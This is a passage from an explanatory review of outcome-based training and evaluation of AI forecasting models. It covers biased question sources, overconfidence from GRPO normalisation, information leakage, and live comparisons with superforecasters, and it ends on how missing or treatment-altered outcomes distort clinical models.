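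The world may also change between training and use. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic questions during a boom may do badly in a downturn. Developers often work with a short stretch of history because they need events from after a model's training text ends. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* and *ALPHABET* each cover about seven months, and the test questions come from the months just after, so neither test could detect that kind of failure.

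Outcomes from the same period are also correlated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2024 forecasting American politics for 2025. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner has about an even chance of appearing highly skilled across hundreds of questions, even though they amount to little more than one bet.

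### Why noise averages out and bias doesn't

Suppose that 30% of announced strikes go ahead and that nothing in the news helps anyone tell which ones. The right forecast is 30%, but no single outcome will ever confirm it, because each strike either happens or doesn't. As the formula for the expected Brier score showed, this randomness adds $q(1-q)$ to the average penalty whatever the forecaster says. It therefore doesn't favour any particular forecast. Over $n$ similar cases, the forecast with the best average score is the share of strikes that went ahead, which typically misses the true probability by

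$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

Now suppose that newspapers report every strike that goes ahead but only a quarter of those that unions call off. For every 100 announced strikes, a developer who writes questions from these reports will find 30 that went ahead and about 17 that were called off, so the strike goes ahead in 63% of the questions. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of a model that learns the share of strikes that go ahead in its training data.

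| Similar past cases | Fair sample | Questions from news reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 59 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 33 |

More cases almost eliminate the first error but barely reduce the second, and testing may not reveal the second error either. On new questions from the same newspapers, a forecast of 63% has an expected Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. On a fair sample of strikes, its expected score would be 0.32, which is much worse.

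Paleka and colleagues note that news favours events that happen and seldom mentions uninteresting ones that don't. They found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based dataset. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news skews their questions. Asking for names instead of yes or no doesn't remove the skew, because a question about who will become prime minister by July is usually written only if somebody did. *Future-as-Label* uses a safer approach, in which the question exists before anyone looks up the answer. But it leaves out events that couldn't be resolved with high confidence, and those may differ from the rest.

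Mistakes in recording outcomes can bias what a model learns, even when they look like random noise. If a program records the wrong outcome 5% of the time, events with a true probability of 90% will appear to happen 86% of the time, and events with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen 5.9% of the time. A model trained on those records will learn the wrong figures, and adding more records with the same error rate won't correct them. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated system that records outcomes. Errors at that rate matter a great deal for forecasts of rare disasters, though little for forecasts of a close election.

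### How a common algorithm turns 90% into 100%

The averaging argument depends on the training algorithm preserving the balance of the score. Standard GRPO does not preserve it, because it divides each answer's grade by the spread of rewards within the group.

Take an event with a true probability of 90% and a model whose forecasts are already close to that. If the event happens, the Brier reward pushes the forecast up with a force of $2(1-0.9) = 0.2$. If it doesn't, the reward pushes the forecast down with a force of $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. The small upward push comes nine times as often as the large downward one, so the two balance:

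$$0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.18.$$

Suppose the group contains two forecasts, 88% and 92%, for an event with a 90% chance of happening. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.004 above the group's average. If it doesn't, the higher forecast scores 0.036 below. Weighted by probability, the gain and the loss cancel. But the spread of the rewards is also 0.004 in the first case and 0.036 in the second, so dividing by it gives the higher forecast a grade of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Its average grade is then 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training keeps raising the model's forecast even though it was already right.

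The division does less harm in mathematics because each problem has a fixed correct answer. It changes how much each problem counts but not which answer gets the best grade.

The drift feeds on itself. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, dividing by the spread makes training behave locally as if outcome $k$ had probability

$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

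where $q(k)$ is the true probability given the model's evidence, $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards if outcome $k$ happens, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. In the example, the spread is nine times as large when the event doesn't happen, so true odds of 9 to 1 act like odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Once the forecasts have climbed to 98.8%, the same formula gives odds of 729 to 1, or 99.9%. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability to the wrong outcome.

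Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had found the problem for yes-or-no outcomes. They made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a known probability, and rewarded forecasts with the logarithmic score. With the division, forecasts went to 99%, the highest value allowed, in every category with a true probability above 50%, and to 1% in every category below. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Both versions were on the right side of 50% equally often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

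They saw the same effect when they trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. They didn't train a model with the Brier score, but their calculations for it showed a similar bias towards overconfidence.

The forecasting studies fit this account. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, but the model trained with ordinary GRPO gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, after reasoning that this was only very unlikely. Removing the division caused some of the model's reasoning to turn into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese. The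 researchers added penalties for this when they trained on a larger set of questions, and 13.1% of the forecasts were then extreme.

Ye and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger model, with 106 billion parameters. Whether they used the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward, the division worsened both scores, mostly by harming calibration, while accuracy didn't change significantly. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest probabilities, because the algorithm can alter the reward before the model learns from it.

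### Outcomes or market prices as the target

Even an unbiased signal may be too noisy to learn from quickly. Levy (2025) tested this in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward depended on how close it came to the answer. In the other, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no from it, and scored the model against that result. An answer of 60, for example, would count as 100 with 60% probability and as 0 otherwise.

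After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right, and the one trained on random draws got about 65%. That was slightly worse than a model rewarded only for using the correct format, which got about 67.5%. Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real events, and they ended up answering 50% to every question.

These results probably understate how well training on outcomes works. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the spread of rewards and says this weakens the results on outcome-based training. In the arithmetic experiment, the division would push an answer of 60 towards 100, adding a systematic error to the noise. It less easily explains why the other models settled on 50%. The number of examples, 512, is also small compared with the other studies.

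Levy's alternative was to reward the model for matching the market's price. A price is an estimate of the probability, so the model learns more from each question. Suppose the market in the strike example is always 5 points too high. A single outcome typically misses the true probability by 46 points, so the price is a much better guide. But the average of 84 similar outcomes also typically misses by about 5 points, and the average of a larger number is a better guide than the price. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a simple model of how news arrives. They recommend training on prices where similar events are rare and on outcomes where they are common, and add that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market.

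Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on prices from 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and it matched the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, did. This shows that the small model learned to imitate the crowd, which is not quite the same as forecasting events. Models with seven billion parameters did no better, and Levy suspects that the short news summaries given to all the models limited their performance. One summary included the false conclusion that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down in the way the question specified. The trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market was at about 1%.

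### What the trained forecasters achieved

Studies that rewarded models for real outcomes report better results than Levy's. The table gives Brier scores on questions that resolved after the training questions. The scores from Ye and colleagues use Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Study and test | Before training | After training | Best other model in the comparison |
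|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| *Future-as-Label*, 293 questions from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| *Future-as-Label*, 500 machine-written questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Ye and colleagues, 230 Polymarket events | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Ye and colleagues, 343 questions from FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

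For the top-row result, Turtel and colleagues added about 100,000 machine-written questions to the 10,000 from Polymarket and averaged seven forecasts for each test question. The model was more accurate and better calibrated than o1, but the market scored much better than both, at 0.151. In a simulation with small bets on every question, the model still made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, almost all of it on questions where the market's probability was between 40% and 60%.

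The improvement is largest on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model fell by 27% on these questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. On the machine-written questions, the Brier score fell by 19%. Simple rescaling may have been enough to produce some of the Metaculus gain. An average calibration error of 0.22 adds at least $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$ to the Brier score, so rescaling the untrained model's probabilities could have lowered its score from 0.247 to about 0.20 without teaching it anything about the world. *Future-as-Label* compares the trained model with larger models and with combined forecasts, but not with a rescaled version of the untrained model.

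Most of the researchers on these two studies also have a commercial interest, because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting technology and uses its own system to generate training questions. Two other groups provide evidence too. Ye and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and Amazon, and Chandak and colleagues work at research institutes in Tübingen. Chandak's group trained an eight-billion-parameter model on their news questions and tested it on 302 later ones from different outlets. It achieved a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size.

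Chandak and colleagues also had to adjust the reward. They began with the reward from RLCR, which gives little extra for being right when confidence is low, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. They then added another point for being right. This made it worth attempting answers that were unlikely to be right, and the model still scored best by reporting its confidence honestly. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% of cases, and accuracy improved.

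The most recent result warrants more caution. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used 2,113 Polymarket questions to train a model that does its own web searches. On 265 later questions the model scored 0.254 (lower is better), ahead of all four commercial models tested. The best of those, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256. If two models' scores on a question typically differ by 0.1, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.006 over 265 questions, three times the gap here. Both models also did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, and much worse than the market, which scored about 0.189.

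The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those with a market probability between 10% and 90%. The gains from training are clearer on other measures. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79% of the time. It also cost about 5% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers work for Future Principle, which has released the training environment for others to use.

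These studies count against Wheeler and Jeunen's claim that language models can't cope with wicked environments. After training on resolved questions, several models forecast later events better than before. But the developers had first removed the delay and chosen questions with clear answers, much as the organisers of the forecasting tournaments did. The market also did better than the trained models in the studies that compared them.

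### When the past gives away the answer

All of this depends on keeping later information from the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the material a model reads contains later information, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome during training. Either can make a poor forecaster look good. Both do further harm during training by rewarding the model for spotting clues that a real question about the future won't contain.

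Search engines are a common source of feature leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, and the results were largely about American politics, although the date gained that meaning only with the 2021 attack on the Capitol. One page had the wrong date. Another really was from before 2020, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later, and checking dates can't catch that kind of leak.

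A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model can infer that the answer is no if the question appears in a 2025 test made up only of settled questions. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for this kind of reason. The remedy is to use only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

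Questions written from articles tend to contain details that nobody would have known in advance. Paleka and colleagues quote one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. When they trained a forecasting model on questions with these leaks, it became worse at forecasting. It learned more from 10,000 questions that had been cleaned and filtered than from 30,000 that had only had the leaks removed.

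The order of training questions can also leak answers. A model that has just learned who won an election has an unfair advantage on a question about that year's primaries. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained on their questions only once, in date order. They report that a model that sees the same questions again essentially "learns the future". But Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained in date order always knows the recent past, so it practises only short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled questions, which suggests that this leak did little damage in their data.

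Developers have become more careful about keeping outcomes out of search results. Chandak and colleagues searched a fixed news archive instead of the live web and used only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages with late dates, and had a language model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome. Such filters can still miss leaks, and they can also remove legitimate evidence. The safest check is still to forecast events that haven't happened yet.

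### Did the model reason well or get lucky?

Grading by outcome can also reward bad reasoning. Once an event has happened, the answer that gave it the highest probability gets the best grade in its group, even if its argument was nonsense. Chandak and colleagues note that poor reasoning has about an even chance of reaching the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. They prefer questions that ask for a name, partly because a baseless guess among 20 plausible names would be right only one time in 20. Even so, their model did best overall when its training included some yes-or-no questions, because training on names alone didn't improve its answers to ordinary Metaculus questions.

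Whether this does lasting harm depends on whether the bad argument comes up again. A model that tends to assume incumbents win will meet many who lose, and training with a proper score will correct the habit. An argument that fits only one event gets no such correction, and the model may memorise that a particular candidate won, along with a story about why. Lee and colleagues therefore treat forecasts that approach 0% or 100% during training as a warning that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

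An example from Afifi and colleagues shows how little a single outcome reveals about the quality of a forecast. The task was to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Their trained model first put the chance at 8%, based on old news about his withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement. It raised this to 75% after finding an article on current negotiations, then lowered it to 20% because the talks were going through mediators. Claude Opus 4.5's forecast was 35%. No meeting took place, so the trained model got the better score. But if the true chance had been 35%, the less accurate forecast of 20% would still have scored better 65% of the time.

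Good scores over many questions are stronger evidence, but they don't show how a model reached its forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their calibrated models may not have reasoned rigorously about uncertainty. A model could learn to give moderate probabilities and write a plausible argument for them.

Ye and colleagues tested more directly what their model had learned. They collected the articles it found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set alone. Every model did better with the articles found after training, including two from other companies that had no part in the training. Memorising past events can't explain that, so the trained model must have become better at finding useful evidence. But the improvement was small, 0.011 to 0.016 in Brier score. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06. More than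 half of that advantage, 0.035, remained when both saw only the question, so much of what the model learned was probably how to state sensible probabilities when evidence is thin.

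## How do AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters?

In a live test, forecasters give their probabilities before the outcome is known, so it can't leak into their forecasts. Several early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters relied on past questions instead. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system scored better only because its builders had rescaled its forecasts but not the crowd's, and another researcher found that the result didn't hold on different questions.

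Two live tests provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which automated forecasters, known as bots, compete against a team of professional forecasters.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

Half of the questions on ForecastBench are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The rest are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

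AI systems answer new questions in every round, but the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. The two groups therefore answered different questions, and a raw Brier score would favour whoever had the easier ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains from the benchmark's code that the organisers correct for this on market questions by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative score means that a forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

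The leaderboard then converts the adjusted scores to an index on which forecasting 50% on every question scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The conversion depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, so only figures from the same date are comparable. For example, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed.

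In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. The test therefore didn't detect a difference, but this doesn't show that there is none.

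Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgment, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

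The institute cautions that the results are more consistent with AI matching the best human forecasters than with AI leading them, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval doesn't need to correct for question difficulty, because people and bots answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy and clear explanations, answered 99 of the bots' questions in the spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other questions, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the shared ones. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

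Each team's forecasts are combined, usually by taking the median, and the bot team then gets a score on each question of

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}.$$

The score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the professionals', so zero means the teams are level. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave a 33% probability to an outcome to which the professionals gave 40%. The last two rows of the table are from 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score.

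| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equal teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But the interval also allows a real lead of several points for either side. The bots did not improve steadily over the first four seasons, then closed almost the whole gap within a year. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

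The professionals look stronger in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. A team of lower-ranked bots can still match the professional team, because combining forecasts cancels some of their separate mistakes. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The professionals may gain less from being combined, since they could read and discuss one another's forecasts beforehand.

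The bots' results also varied between questions, even though the average was near zero. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored +3.47 on questions that asked for a number, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, and only nine of the questions were multiple-choice.

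Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on 20 August, before the contest had ended. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he describes these results as more like exhibitions than rigorous contests.

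Luck matters a lot in a contest with about 50 questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. One Preseen bot fell from the top ten to 40th. Alexander also met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even if every such story is true, founders whose bots lost money are less likely to tell theirs, so the stories provide the same selective feedback as the personnel manager's records.

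### The objection to a frozen baseline

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives. Experiments from the tournament years found that teamwork improves accuracy, so the 2024 forecasts probably understate how accurate superforecasters can be.

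The company also doubts that market questions require much judgment. Its examples are whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record and whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. A forecaster can rely largely on climate records and sports statistics for these, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations for which there is little data.

Some superforecasters made similar points before the July announcement. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one participant's warning that, if enough systems were tested, one would eventually pass the mark by chance. This possibility is a good reason to distrust the top entry's exact position. It is a weaker explanation for why 17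 entries passed the superforecasters on dataset questions, although entries that use similar models to answer the same questions can all get lucky together.

FutureEval addresses much of the complaint about the baseline. Its professionals make new forecasts every season, have three days for each question and can talk to one another, yet the bot team still matched them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every tournament "by a large margin". That finding was true of results up to mid-2025 but not of spring 2026. The objection about questions is harder to answer, because FutureEval's questions also resolve within months and often concern company reports, prices and official statistics.

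Good Judgment's evidence for human judgment comes mainly from forecasts of US interest rates. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system did about as well as the market on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The AI's explanations showed it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but one outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was best. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and a long record of doing so would be much better evidence.

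### Beating the price on the screen

Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price when they answer a market question, so a system could score fairly well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated every price shown would have scored about 70.9 on the market index in August 2026. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better than that. The benchmark's organisers also tested simple models with and without access to the price. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the latter is little better than always answering 50%. These models had no access to current news, so the experiment doesn't show how much a system with good search tools depends on the price.

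Dominus then tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of 527 entries would look good by luck. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to test these two without a correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

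The test is also harsher than Dominus suggests in writing that the 442 entries did worse than the price "they were handed". The adjusted score compares each forecast with the price on the day forecasts were due. The price on display was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 for the newer one. Some entries that did worse than the newer price may therefore have improved on the one they saw. The newer price is a fair standard for a system that looks up live prices, but the entrants don't publish whether theirs do.

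The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so the prices don't give AI an unfair advantage. They do make parity easier to reach, because two forecasters who start from a good price and change it a little will get similar scores even if one has much better judgment. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. On ForecastBench, a forecaster's margin over the price is a better measure of judgment than the total score, and only a few entries have shown any judgment by that measure.

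### How much comes from feedback training?

Most of the leading systems use general-purpose models that their builders didn't train. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. In a survey after the spring FutureEval tournament, the ten best-placed outside builders who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. Such models have already had both preference-based and outcome-based training, and a tournament score can't separate their effects. But the tournaments provide some evidence about what builders add.

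The choice of model matters most, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Metaculus runs dozens of bots with the same instructions but different models, and scores on its measure of forecasting skill rise by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out. Letting a model reason for longer also helps. In spring, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting, and the version that reasoned more won in all eight pairs Metaculus tested.

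A scaffold is the program that organises a model's research and forecasts. In autumn 2025, a good scaffold added 5 to 11 points, about as much as nine months of model progress. Scaffolds have become more important since. The best single-prompt bot came second in the Q2 2025 tournament but 18th in spring 2026.

Search is essential, but the choice of search engine seems to matter little. In a live test, one system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search. Eleven bots that used the same model with different search set-ups mostly scored too close together to rank. Combining forecasts also helps if the forecasters are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten.

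Many AI forecasting systems use past outcomes to adjust the model's forecasts, which is simpler than training the model. Builders often do this with Platt scaling, which fits a formula to resolved questions and then uses it to move all new forecasts towards or away from 50%. On forecasts from the first half of 2025, this improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A small amount of feedback therefore corrected part of the bots' miscalibration.

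Bot builders also learn from outcomes. About two thirds of the prize-winners in autumn 2025 reviewed their bots' records by hand, and some found faults such as confused units or dates. A tournament with hundreds of questions that resolve within months is a fairly kind learning environment for builders. They put what they learn into the scaffold, even if the model's parameters never change.

The evidence for training the model itself on outcomes is weaker. The forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on resolved questions and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's much stronger general model, Gemini 3 Pro. But the test used past questions, and Mantic's tournament entries may not have used the trained model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a live result from Lightning Rod, whose researchers trained forecasters in two of the studies described earlier. Lightning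 Rod's Foresight-32B model reached first place on the sports questions of ProphetArena, another forecasting benchmark, though success on sports may not carry over to politics. Torchcast, which had the top three entries in the preliminary results on dataset questions, combines its own trained models with commercial ones, so it's unclear how much the trained models contributed to its success.

A system's accuracy also depends on what it learns to match. Metaculus tuned a bot's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's users. The tuned bot did better when judged against those users' forecasts, but on live questions it scored 2.76, while the original scored 4.71. This fits Lee and colleagues' warning that a model trained only on the crowd's estimates will struggle to beat the crowd, although Metaculus lists several other possible explanations.

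Outcome-based training has so far made smaller models forecast nearly as well as the best general ones, but there is little live evidence that it can produce a better forecaster than those models. A direct test would be to train one copy of a leading model on resolved questions and enter it in a tournament alongside an unmodified copy, with the same search tools and scaffold for both. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists training a leading model for forecasting as work still to be done, since the company that owns the model would have to cooperate.

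### Are people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Alexander's essay quotes their argument that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit this sets.

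The expected Brier score has such a limit, which depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows only from national news that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning can't expect a score below 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose local records show that three in five such candidates have a 90% chance and the rest have a 15% chance. Someone who reads those records can expect a score of about 0.105, so part of the error that nobody could remove using national news came from a lack of information.

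De Neufville believes AI's greatest advantage is in research. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He used to think AI's weaker judgment would hold it back, but now suspects that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. His argument weakens the case that AI forecasters can't surpass the human level, but only for events where useful evidence exists and people haven't had time to find it.

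The results so far fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for AI matching professional forecasters, so the bots' rise from −20 to about zero isn't evidence against it. AI's success on dataset questions is barely relevant, because the prediction is about geopolitics. The evidence would count against the prediction if AI clearly and repeatedly beat a team of professionals on political questions. It would support the prediction if bots stayed level with professionals for several years while the underlying models kept improving at other tasks. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

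That may be optimistic, because small leads are hard to detect. With the variation seen in spring 2026, a FutureEval season of 99 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about five points. Detecting a two-point lead with the same reliability would take around 650 questions. A test restricted to geopolitics would have far fewer questions per season.

Professional forecasters also use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If professionals start from a bot's forecast and adjust it, the gap between professionals and bots could stay near zero while both improve, and it would look as if forecasting had reached its limit. To tell whether this was happening, organisers would need a second team of professionals to answer the same questions without AI.

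## Can models learn clinical judgment when outcomes are missing or altered by treatment?

A forecasting question resolves regardless of what forecasters predict, but in medicine many outcomes are missing, and doctors' decisions change many of the others. If a patient with stomach pain goes home with tablets and never comes back, the doctor can't tell whether he recovered, went to another clinic or died. If he comes back healthy, he might have recovered without the tablets.

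### What hospital records leave out

Doctors rarely get feedback on their diagnoses, especially the wrong ones, and they often take silence as a sign that they were right, according to research reviewed in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023).

Doctors also order tests mainly for diseases they suspect, so a disease that nobody suspected may never enter the record. Suppose a heart condition affects 10% of the men and 10% of the women at a clinic. Doctors order the right test for 80% of the men who have it but only 40% of the women, whose symptoms look less typical. The records will show the condition in 8% of men and 4% of women. A model trained on them will estimate that women face half the risk men do, and it will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records. The personnel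 manager also lacked results for the applicants he turned down, but he knew those results were missing, whereas the clinic has recorded the untested women as healthy.

### How good treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe

The best-known case of treatment distorting what a model learns involves pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

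The table shows how this can happen, with invented death rates.

| Patients with pneumonia | With ordinary care | With intensive care | In the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 5% | 5%, since all had intensive care |
| Without asthma | 10% | 2.5% | 10%, since all had ordinary care |

For asthma patients who get this hospital's usual care, 5% is the right forecast of the risk of death. A model that predicts 5% will get the best possible Brier score, and more records of the same kind will only confirm the figure. But if the hospital starts using the model to decide who needs intensive care, it will give asthma patients ordinary care because their predicted risk is low, and 20 out of every 100 will die instead of five.

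Nobody can correct this mistake beforehand from the records, because they contain no asthma patients who had ordinary care. Including a few such patients might make the mistake worse. Suppose doctors keep the 20 mildest cases out of every 100 asthma patients on an ordinary ward, where 4% of them die. The other 80 would have had a 24% risk of death there, but intensive care cuts it to 6%. The records would then show a death rate of 4% with ordinary care and 6% with intensive care, so intensive care would appear harmful even though it prevents three quarters of deaths among the patients who receive it. Researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment also affects how the patient does.

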